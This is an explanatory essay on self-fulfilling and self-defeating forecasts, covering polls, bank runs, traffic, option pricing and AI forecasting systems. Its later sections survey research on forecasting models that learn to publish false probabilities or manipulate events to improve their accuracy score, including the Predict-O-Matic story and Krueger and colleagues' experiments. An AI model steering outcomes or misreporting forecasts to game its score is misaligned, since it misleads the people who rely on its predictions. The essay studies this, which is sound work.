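This is exact if R is a straight line and roughly right for small mistakes if R is a curve. Suppose the self-consistent forecast is 50 and a pollster publishes 55. With a slope of 0.1, the result rises to 50.5 and the pollster appears to have missed by 4.5 points. With a slope of 0.9, it rises to 54.5 and the apparent miss is 0.5 points. With a slope of −0.5, it falls to 47.5 and the apparent miss is 7.5 points. The visible error is (1 − s) × e, so a forecaster's mistake looks smaller than it is when the slope is between 0 and 1, and larger when the slope is negative.

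The slope also changes the effect of real news. If an event would raise the outcome by one point with the forecast unchanged, a forecaster who wants to stay accurate must raise the forecast too, which moves the outcome again. For a slope s between −1 and 1, these repeated adjustments bring the total change in the outcome to 1/(1 − s) points. A slope of 0.5 doubles the effect of the news, and a slope of −0.5 cuts it by a third. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, showed that such a multiplier can arise when each person's best choice rises with what others choose, and that the same condition can produce several equilibria.

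Where the slope is above 1, a small change in the forecast can move the outcome from one equilibrium to another. In the invented electorate with self-consistent forecasts of 42, 48 and 62, the slope was 2 for forecasts between 45 and 55. Suppose each new poll there equals the result that the last one would have produced. If the first poll is 49, the polls run 49, 50, 52, 56, 62. If it is 47, they run 47, 46, 44, 42, so a two-point difference in the first poll decides who wins. Manso's credit cliff works the same way, with lenders in place of voters.

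### Copying others or avoiding them

Depositors and lenders gain by doing what they expect others to do, while drivers gain by avoiding the routes and times they expect others to choose. If a forecast of a jam at five o'clock persuades enough people to leave at four, the jam will form at four instead.

In Palacio-Vera's model, the slope is 1 if everyone copies ("trackers") and −1 if everyone does the opposite ("hermits"). It is about zero if trackers and hermits are equally common, even though nearly everybody is reacting. The effects of bandwagon and underdog voters can cancel out in the same way.

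The effect also depends on what outcome people want, but only if each person can act on that preference alone. Merton's depositors would all have preferred the bank to survive, yet each protected himself by joining the queue to withdraw his money. By contrast, someone who stays at home during an epidemic reduces both their own risk and other people's, so a frightening projection tends to defeat itself. It may not do so if people think precautions are useless, as in the experiment that found fatalism about Covid-19.

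People also need time to react, and sometimes only one side has enough. General American Life had only seven days to find the money its lenders demanded. In Liberia, the American treatment units opened too late to make much difference.

Rules can force people to react to a forecast whatever they believe or want. They also concentrate the effect at a cutoff, such as the investment-grade line, where the response function jumps and no single slope describes it. Wisconsin's dropout scores came with no such rule.

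Away from cutoffs, one can think of the slope as a product of several steps. Suppose a fifth of people hear a forecast, they move their own expectations halfway towards it, and each one-point change in the average expectation moves the outcome by 0.4 points. The slope is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.04. Central banks lose influence over households at the first two steps, hearing the forecast and adjusting expectations. Multiplying fractions gives a small slope unless people also react to one another.

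### Do traffic forecasts cause the jams they warn of?

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how a shared forecast affects a choice between two identical roads. Each road takes 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, in proportion to the share of drivers on it. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey, the lowest possible average. The drivers were 50 copies of an OpenAI language model, and each chose a road every day for 60 simulated days.

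When the agents knew only their own recent travel times, nearly all of them changed roads every day. The congestion moved with them, and the average journey took 96 minutes. Palacio-Vera's model predicts this for hermits who fully correct their expectations after each mistake. If the hermits corrected their expectations only partly, the swings would die down.

A daily tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before reduced the average journey to 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so the emptier road might become congested. The share of agents following the tip fell from 54% to 4%, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. The warning of congestion kept the named road almost empty, with 3 agents on it and 47 on the other. Any of those 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

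People did much better, with twelve groups of 20 averaging about 62 minutes whether they saw the previous day's travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others avoided it just as consistently, so their reactions largely cancelled out. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. They averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

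The size of the effect therefore depends partly on how similar the members of the audience are. But the large effect was specific to certain models and settings. The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes for agents built on two other companies' models. All the agents' prompts also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to avoid the tip.

The effect also depends on how many people receive the forecast. In groups of 20 agents, Ezaki and colleagues gave some the tip with the warning and the rest the previous day's travel times. The average journey was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with 5 agents warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of the agents who saw travel times chose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those who saw the warning, so warning roughly 30% of the group brings the overall share choosing that road close to half.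 *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) reports a related result from a mathematical model, in which drivers overreact to out-of-date travel times, but less severely if only some drivers receive them.

The best evidence from real roads comes from a Google experiment reported in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). On alternating days over six months, Google Maps penalized about 100 busy stretches of road in each of ten American cities when choosing routes, which sent some drivers another way. This changed the recommended route for under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that received the diverted traffic.

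Treating a road as slow thus made it faster, so the slope is negative. However, drivers saw a recommended route, not a forecast of congestion. The summary also does not give the size of the added cost, so the result shows the slope's direction but not its steepness.

Simulations give conflicting results on whether navigation apps help traffic overall. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), Google's simulation of Salt Lake City, found that the app saved its users 6.5% of their travel time on average in the light traffic of the pandemic. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated several apps in Florence, Milan and Rome. When every driver followed an app, traffic used up to 14% fewer stretches of road than when nobody did.

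In heavy traffic in Rome, emissions fell when only some drivers used a navigation app. As more drivers used one, emissions for four of the six services rose above the level without any app, by as much as 9%. In Milan, several services cut emissions by about a fifth even when everyone used them. Cornacchia and colleagues used routes based on typical traffic, so their simulated apps could not steer drivers away from jams the apps had just caused. Real apps can, which probably makes them less harmful than the simulated ones.

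### A formula that traders helped to make true

An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a set date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how market prices moved towards it. Black and Scholes had found that prices in a New York broker's records fit the formula only approximately, and prices on the options exchange that opened in Chicago that year were at first even further from it. By the late 1970s the gaps were too small to matter economically.

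Traders helped to close the gaps between market prices and those given by the Black-Scholes formula. Black sold sheets of the formula's prices, and traders used them to find options that were expensive or cheap compared with others on the same share. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which pushed prices towards the formula. The economist Robert C. Merton, who worked on the theory with Black and Scholes, wrote that "reality will eventually imitate theory". The formula also assumed that traders could borrow freely, and regulators later moved closer to this assumption by letting professional options traders buy shares entirely with borrowed money if their holdings stayed close to the ratio that the theory recommended.

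MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that option pricing theory succeeded because markets changed to suit it, not because it described an existing pattern. This is hard to prove by comparing prices before and after 1973, because computers were also making trading cheaper and traders might have been learning the correct prices. MacKenzie replies that if the Black-Scholes formula had been correct all along, it should have stayed correct, but it has fitted prices less well since the stock market crash of October 1987. The worse fit shows that the formula was not permanently correct, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier fit came from people using it.

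MacKenzie links the formula's poorer fit after 1987 to the crash itself, which was almost impossible under the formula's assumptions about share prices, and to traders' caution afterwards. The poorer fit would count as a self-defeating effect only if use of the formula had caused the crash or the new pattern of prices.

Not every formula could have become accurate through use. In his later book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), MacKenzie imagines that an algebra mistake had doubled the formula's prices. Buyers would have lost money systematically and others could have profited from the mistake, so traders would soon have abandoned the formula. The chance to profit by correcting a forecast limits how far it can move a price. Merton's depositors had no such incentive to correct the forecast, since someone who knew that the bank was sound could still lose money by not joining the queue.

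### How large are the measured effects?

The table lists the effects that researchers have identified most convincingly, through random assignment, a natural experiment or a comparison around a cutoff.

| Domain | Design | What varied | Effect | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal debt | New rating scale (Adelino and colleagues) | Rating, up about half a notch | Yields about 0.4 points lower | Self-fulfilling for borrowing costs, unknown for defaults |
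| Company debt | Sovereign ceiling (Almeida and colleagues) | Rating, lowered with the country's | Investment fell 6.3 points more, as a share of capital | Probably self-fulfilling, but defaults not measured |
| Turnout | New voting day (Morton and colleagues) | Knowing the result before voting | Turnout about 11 points lower | Unclear |
| Vote choice | Simulated campaigns (Roy and colleagues) | Access to polls | Leader about 1 point higher, not significant | Self-fulfilling, if real |
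| Inflation | Random information (Coibion and colleagues) | Reading the Fed's forecast | Expected inflation 1.07 points lower at once, 0.24 after three months | Towards the forecast, in beliefs only |
| Web search | Random reordering (Mendler-Dünner and colleagues) | Top result, down one place | Share of clicks fell from 43% to 24% | Self-fulfilling |
| News comments | Random votes (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor) | One false up-vote | Final rating 25% higher | Self-fulfilling |
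| Teaching | Pooled experiments (Biggs) | Pupils falsely described as promising | IQ 0.32 standard deviations higher | Self-fulfilling |
| School dropout | Cutoff between risk groups (Perdomo and colleagues) | Higher-risk label | Graduation about 5% higher, compatible with no effect | Self-defeating, if real |
| Crime | Random days (Mohler and colleagues) | Patrols guided by an algorithm | Crime 7.4% lower | Self-defeating |
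| Traffic | Alternating days (Arora and Kreidieh) | Added cost for busy roads | Speeds about 2% higher | Self-defeating |

The experimental evidence doesn't cover epidemics or life support, where the effects may be largest. Nobody has randomly varied a national epidemic projection, and it would be unethical to give doctors false prognoses.

None of these effects is strictly a slope, because calculating one requires changing a numerical forecast by a known amount and measuring the outcome in the same units. A search ranking doesn't forecast a percentage of clicks. A credit rating forecasts default, but the studies measured yields and investment. Calculating a slope for ratings would require knowing how much a 0.4-point rise in the interest rate adds to the risk of default.

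In OkCupid's experiment, adding 60 points to the displayed match percentage raised the chance of a conversation by 7 percentage points for bad matches and 4 for good ones. That gives slopes of about 0.12 and 0.07 percentage points per point added. These slopes are rough because the match percentage was not meant as the chance of a conversation.

Carvalho and colleagues' doubtful estimate for downgrades below investment grade would imply a far steeper slope. If a downgrade raised the forecast yearly default rate from almost zero to just under 4%, an effect of 3 percentage points would mean a slope of about 0.8.

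### Why the famous cases mislead

People tend to remember the forecasts that seem to have had large effects. Suppose 100 forecasts each move their outcomes by 1 point, but other influences add random variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. About nine of the forecasts will seem to have had an effect of more than 5 points, and those nine will average about 6.4. Anyone who collects only those cases will overestimate the effect by a factor of about six.

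*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, an online collection, includes Clinton's defeat and the Ebola projection, and marks some of its examples as speculative. In both cases, it is easy to credit the forecast with everything that happened afterwards. A reader's comment on the collection adds the option formula as another example. Black and Scholes had already found that the formula approximately fit market prices before it was published, although the comment claims that prices then "could be almost anywhere".

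The collection also describes an apparently fake poll from 2017 that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting market PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63, then recovered to 70 by the end of the day.

Other famous cases come from unusually sensitive situations, such as companies with severe rating triggers or states decided by tiny margins. If Clinton had lost Michigan by ten points, the same effect on turnout would not have changed the result, and few people would have asked whether the forecasts were to blame.

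## Does training for accuracy reward changing the world?

Engineers usually train a forecasting model to match recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The model's error can fall because it learns more about the world. If people act on its predictions, the error can also fall because the predictions change the world in ways that make outcomes easier to predict, which is called steering.

When a forecast affects its outcome, the forecast with the best expected score nearly always steers that outcome to some degree. Training doesn't always reward steering, though. A model fitted to old records can't lower its error by influencing events, because those events are over. But if a company tries several models on real users and keeps the one with the lowest error, it may well pick one that steers outcomes, even if nobody intended it.

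### Learning and steering

Machine-learning theory long assumed that a model's predictions don't affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that started the field. They describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and write D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. D plays the same role as the response function R, but it covers a whole population and can include changes in people's characteristics as well as in outcomes. For example, loan applicants may rearrange their finances to get a better score from a bank's model.

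Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's error after deployment into two parts. If φ is the model in use now and θ is its replacement, then

Error(θ, D(θ)) = Error(θ, D(φ)) + [Error(θ, D(θ)) − Error(θ, D(φ))]

Learning reduces the first term on the right, which is the new model's error on today's data. The bracket is the change in the model's error once people react to it, and steering makes that change negative.

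Suppose an event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.4p when a forecaster publishes the probability p. The forecaster's loss is the squared error, (outcome − p)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 1/3, and its expected loss is 0.222. The forecaster can reduce the expected loss to 0.200 by publishing 0, which rules the event out, even though it would then happen 20% of the time.

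| | Publish 1/3 | Publish 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event after publication | 33.3% | 20% |
| Expected loss if the chance stayed at 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| Change in loss from the forecast's own effect | 0 | −0.133 |
| Expected loss after publication | 0.222 | 0.200 |

When an event has a one-in-three chance, 0 is a much worse forecast than one in three. Publishing 0 still gives a lower expected loss because it makes the event rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict. If p is the published forecast and q is the event's actual chance, the expected loss is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster could remove, and the second is the penalty for publishing the wrong number. Publishing 0 cuts the uncertainty from 0.222 to 0.16 and adds a penalty of only 0.04.

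### What repeated retraining finds

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model stable if no other model would better fit the data that results from using it. They call a model optimal if no other model would have lower error when each is tested on the data that results from its own use. In the example, the stable forecast is 1/3 and the optimal forecast is 0.

Companies commonly respond to changing data by retraining their models on the latest records. Suppose the forecaster starts with the best-scoring forecast, 0. The event then happens 20% of the time, so retraining raises the forecast to 0.2. That forecast raises the event's chance to 0.28, and further rounds of retraining give forecasts of 0.28, 0.312 and 0.325, approaching 1/3. The first round already moves away from the best-scoring forecast because retraining fits the latest outcomes without accounting for the forecast's effect on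 them.

The main theorem of the 2020 paper gives conditions under which retraining settles down like this. It uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature that the loss has as the parameters change. A loss with more curvature has a more sharply defined minimum.
- Smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit.

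If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the example, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity ε has to be below 1. It is 0.4, and each retraining leaves 0.4 of the previous distance to the stable value of 1/3.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the simplified Covid example, where only a forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak, retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 100% and 0%. The optimal forecast is 50%, which is off by 50 percentage points every time. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also construct a loss without strong convexity for which retraining goes back and forth no matter how small the sensitivity is.

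The loss of a neural network generally isn't strongly convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore assumes that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, and studies when retraining finds a stable network under this assumption. The assumption also seems more natural, since the public reacts to a model's predictions and never sees its parameters.

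If the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data, stable and optimal models must lie close together when sensitivity is low. In the example, the gap between them is 0.33, and the theorem's upper bound is 0.4. With a sensitivity of 0.04, the bound would be only 0.04. When a forecast barely affects its outcome, there is little to gain from steering that outcome.

An engineer can check whether a model is stable by collecting new data and looking for a model that fits them better. No similar check exists for optimality, because the data don't show what would happen under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. The retrained cancer model in the radiotherapy example was stable.

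Retraining also doesn't distinguish changes that the model caused from changes that would have happened anyway. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a hospital whose data change both because its population ages and because a triage model alters when patients arrive. Retraining would adapt to both, and the hospital might never learn that its model caused some of the change.

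### Why a good score can require a false forecast

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Squared error and the logarithmic rule are both proper, and the logarithmic rule is equivalent to the loss used to train language models on text. But the guarantee depends on the forecaster having no influence over the outcome. Boeken and colleagues found this assumption stated in a 1956 paper by McCarthy: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever pays for the forecast.

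Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, examined what happens without this assumption when an event either happens or doesn't. In one model the event's chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. If p is the honest forecast and α is the slope of the response, the best forecast under squared error is

p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α)

for slopes below 0.5, or the nearest possible probability if the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1. With p = 1/3 and α = 0.4, the result is exactly 0, as in the example above. With a slope of 0.1, it is 31.25%, only two points below the honest figure. The forecaster exaggerates in either case, giving unlikely events too low a probability and likely events too high a one.

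Chan's second model covers forecasts that partly defeat themselves. The closer a forecast is to certainty, the more it moves the event's chance towards 50%, as when a sure winner's supporters stay at home. Here the best-scoring forecast is more cautious than the original probability. If the original chance is 80%, publishing 80% lowers it to 69%. The self-consistent forecast, which matches the event's chance after publication, is about 73%. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast is about 68%, after which the event happens about 76% of the time. Lowering the forecast from 80% to 73% corrects for the effect of publishing it, so only the further reduction to 68% counts as steering.

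Chan proves that no proper scoring rule removes the problem in either model, except when the original probability is 0, 50% or 100%. Fining forecasters when an audit catches them misreporting reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to almost any smooth response. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of also being self-consistent, excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

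If the forecaster in the example lowers the honest forecast of 1/3 by one percentage point, the penalty for misreporting is the square of the gap between the forecast and the event's probability, about 0.00004. The event also becomes slightly less likely, which reduces the penalty from uncertainty by about 0.0013, over thirty times as much. Because a proper scoring rule barely penalizes a small misreport, even a small influence on the event can make misreporting worthwhile.

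These lies can be small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under squared error, the best-scoring forecast of a single event differs from the event's true chance by at most the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. A slope of 0.1 limits the miss to 5 percentage points, and a slope of 0.4 limits it to 20. In the example, the forecaster who publishes 0 misses by the full 20 points.

In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated responses, the straight-line distance between the published and true probabilities averaged 0.10. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that substantial errors are common in this setting. But the simulated forecasts had much more influence than those in the OkCupid experiment. Their regression line implies an average strength of about 0.56, while the rough slopes from OkCupid were around 0.1.

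When there are two outcomes, a proper scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the outcome's probability changes with the forecast. But such a rule is impractical because it must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can keep the forecast that close when there are three or more outcomes.

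### Accuracy has no preference between good and bad outcomes

Restricting a forecaster to self-consistent forecasts would rule out lies, but the forecaster would still have a choice when there are several. Suppose a newspaper's forecast of a bank run is self-consistent at 10%, 50% and 90%. The expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. A forecaster scored only on accuracy would do better with 10% or 90%, where the outcome is less uncertain, but would have no reason to prefer a probable escape to a probable run. If the lowest self-consistent forecast were 20%, its expected squared error would be 0.16, and the forecaster would do best by choosing the 90% chance of a run.

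Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar bank, whose self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. With their response function, the newspaper gets the lowest expected loss by announcing that a run is certain. A run then follows 94.6% of the time, so the forecast is off by only about five percentage points and the expected loss is 0.054. The lowest expected loss from a reassuring forecast is about 0.078. This result doesn't depend on the newspaper being hostile to the bank.

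A forecast can also fail in the opposite way, by matching the outcomes perfectly but giving people no information. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes an event whose chance is one point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Any single published forecast is therefore off by one point. But a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a tiny fraction more will be almost perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time.

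Her expected loss is 0.25, no better than that of someone with no information, and the highest that any forecast can produce here. If she published 0, the event would happen 1% of the time, and if she published 1, it would happen 99% of the time. Her expected loss would be 0.01 either way. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such a situation has to steer the outcome. That is reasonable if someone has decided which outcome is better, but the score can't be used to decide, because it is the same for both.

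Perdomo's paper also shows how a forecaster can find a correct public forecast without knowing how people respond, a question the 1954 theorem left open. The forecaster publishes a forecast, observes the outcome, and chooses the next forecast so that past errors in similar cases balance out. After many rounds, the forecaster makes each new forecast using a rule picked at random from the earlier rounds. These forecasts are calibrated both overall and within each of a chosen set of groups, and the remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

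The method works even when the response to a forecast changes abruptly, as it may when a school helps only pupils below a cutoff. It is practical for dropout scores, where there are thousands of pupils a year, but not for presidential elections, which happen only every four years. It also finds stable forecasts, which may not be optimal, so it can end up at the uninformative forecast in the example.

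### The Predict-O-Matic

None of these results shows that a trained model will find the best-scoring forecast. Researchers and hobbyists argued about whether one would on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019, after Abram Demski published a short story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine trained only to be accurate. In the passages quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, people buy shares and vote according to the machine's answers, so the answers shape events. One character worries that it will make the world grim because "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome". Later a cluster of connections inside the machine begins to plan, and training preserves it because its useful predictions outweigh the errors its manipulation introduces.

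John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, disputed that such a machine would manipulate anyone by default, and offered a prize for good counterarguments. In the comments, Maxwell points out that ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest error on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, which the model's predictions during training can't change. If the records include forecasts that defeated themselves, the model may learn that this happens, like any other fact, but training still doesn't favor forecasts that come true by influence.

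Maxwell and a commenter called evhub argued about whether the machine would recognise itself, and did not reach agreement. Maxwell expected a "dualist" machine, which would treat the Predict-O-Matic as one more object in the world. evhub replied that training favours simple models, and that using the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the Predict-O-Matic is simpler than storing the same information twice. Maxwell compared this to expecting a file-compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code.

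Self-recognition probably matters less than either of them assumed. A model could represent itself in detail and still get no reward for influencing the world if its training data are fixed. Even a very simple model that doesn't represent itself could learn to influence outcomes if its effects on the world count towards its score.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, expected training to favour models that find fixed points if their predictions affect the outcomes used to judge them. Finnveden agreed that this probably won't happen if engineers train a model only on data it cannot affect and then freeze it. This distinction seems right, but the result also depends on how the training uses the new outcomes. Retraining of the kind in the 2020 theorem leads to fixed points, but it doesn't tend to choose the one with the lowest error. For the bank whose self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60%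 and 90%, retraining ends at 10% if the first forecast is a little below 60%, and at 90% if it is a little above.

Demski added that forecasts can become self-fulfilling without any search for fixed points. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do next, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next predictions reinforce it, even if neither the person nor the machine is aiming for that result.

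### When training does reward influence

Selecting among models can reward steering directly. Suppose a company gives different versions of a forecasting model to different cities and keeps the version with the lowest error. In the example with the honest forecast of 1/3, the company would keep a version that always publishes 0, because publishing 0 changes the event in a way that lowers the version's error. This could happen even if every version was trained on old records and nobody could detect a tendency to steer in the training.

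Reinforcement learning on real outcomes can also reward a single model for changing the outcomes it predicts. The program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn higher rewards. If the action is a forecast and the reward is its accuracy, the reward depends partly on how the forecast affects the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues note that any problem in their framework can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning problem.

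Steering is easier to discover by trial and error when the slope is larger. With a slope of 0.4 and an honest forecast of 1/3, publishing 0 lowers the expected loss by 0.022, and about 1,500 outcomes with each forecast would be enough to detect the difference reliably. With a slope of 0.1, the best-scoring forecast lowers the loss by only 0.00035, and detecting that would take nearly two million outcomes with each forecast, which a large website could collect but a macroeconomic forecaster could not.

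Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several training methods in very small artificial worlds. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction, ignoring any effect on later turns, was always zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stopped varying on the next turn and became easy to predict. The learner could therefore reduce its later error by accepting a larger one now.

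Ordinary training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the current error, almost never led the learner to give the false prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave the false prediction, because versions that happened to make their own task easier survived more often. Each learner was little more than two adjustable numbers, so it cannot have been planning anything or have had any idea of itself.

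In the second world, a program played a game against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it one point on the next turn. The researchers set the program to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected. It did so under ordinary reinforcement learning, but when they added population-based training, it often cooperated, giving up immediate reward to improve its later situation.

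This happened even when selection took place after every turn, so that it could not directly reward long-term results. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner which cooperates now has probably cooperated on the previous turn too, which puts it in a better position at selection. A similar failure occurred without any selection among learners in Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In three of five runs, the program cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. A program set to maximize only immediate reward can therefore still act as if it were pursuing future reward.

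Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users an article on a topic increased their interest in that topic, and users who disliked the top articles visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Among recommenders that predicted less than 60% of clicks correctly, those trained this way changed their users less than the others did, but above 60% they changed users more. Rotating the learners between copies of the environment largely prevented steering in the two small worlds but did not work well on the news site.

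The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so it provides no evidence about how much real recommendations change people's interests. It does show that changing only the training method can increase steering, because every recommender in the comparison had the same task and the same measure of accuracy.

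## Can today's AI forecasts already change outcomes?

The best AI forecasters of late 2026, unlike the tiny learners in Krueger's experiments, search the web, read hundreds of sources and put a probability on almost any question about politics, business or science. On some tests they now do about as well as the best human forecasters.

People trade on forecasts made by AI, but there is no good evidence yet that one of these forecasts has changed the event it predicted. The evidence is better for predictions about AI. A fictional scenario probably contributed to a fall in share prices in February 2026, and researchers have found that training a model on text about misbehaving AI can make it misbehave more often.

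### How good the systems are

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people with unusually good forecasting records. Some of its questions come automatically from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

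Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives forecasting scores of 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special preparation. Answering 50% to everything scores 50, and perfect forecasting scores 100. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't, so even the best forecasters leave a lot of uncertainty.

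The comparison has a serious weakness. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for this with a statistical method that it admits is becoming less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 participants worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers, although superforecasters do better in teams. This criticism is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells human forecasts.

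Metaculus, a forecasting website, has people and AI systems answer the same questions. In the summer of 2026, its team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A gap that small could easily be chance, and it was down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still finished above every bot.

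Bots have also risen in the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. A bot first reached the top ten in 2025, finishing eighth. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in that summer's unfinished contest. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds one of these systems, but regards the contest as more of an exhibition than a strict test.

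Most of the leading systems use ordinary language models in a research routine. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and produces the final number. The exact wording of the instructions seems to matter little. *Automated Oracle*, by accelxr, cites a 2025 study that tried 38 prompts on four leading models.

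Some companies also train models of their own for the task, and choosing between them on live questions could reward steering by accident.

### Who acts on the forecasts?

For a forecast to change an outcome, enough people must see it, believe it and act on it. AI has made it much easier for people to see forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether colds and similar infections would become half as common in the United States by 2040. The system cited 212 sources and estimated a 7% chance, which took five minutes and cost $8. A team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

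RAND, an American policy research organisation, wants forecasts on far more questions than its people can handle. In a press report reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2025), Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs RAND's forecasting work, said human forecasters would need months just to make a first forecast on all of them. This shows demand for forecasts, but doesn't show that they change decisions.

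Traders clearly do act on forecasts. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both, but neither claim comes with audited accounts. If every bet were fairly priced, a trader would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for such a gain in an account chosen in advance. But the traders who tell their stories at conferences are the most successful ones, and luck could reasonably explain the best result among several hundred thousand accounts.

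Even if the profits are real, they show only that a forecast was more accurate than the market price, not that it changed the event. A trading system is most likely to change the price itself, and more people may soon have access to such systems. *Sequoia-backed Catalyst raises $30 million to build AI trading agents* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes a start-up that is building them for ordinary investors.

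It is harder to judge how much people trust these forecasts. Alexander (2026) remarks in a later essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously at all. Good Judgment uses AI throughout its work but always keeps people involved in forecasts for clients. A person who checks a forecast may catch a mistake, or may just pass the forecast on with more authority.

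### The same answer for everyone

Alexander also put the question about colds to Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster suggested 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring if the three worked independently. But AI forecasters use the same web pages, and many are built on the same few language models, so they may make the same mistakes.

Suppose each forecast has a typical error of σ percentage points, and the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is then

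σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 independent forecasts each have a typical error of 10 points, their average is off by about 1 point. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 7 points, and adding more forecasts barely helps. People who act on such correlated forecasts will all tend to make the same choice, like the AI drivers who nearly all avoided the same road.

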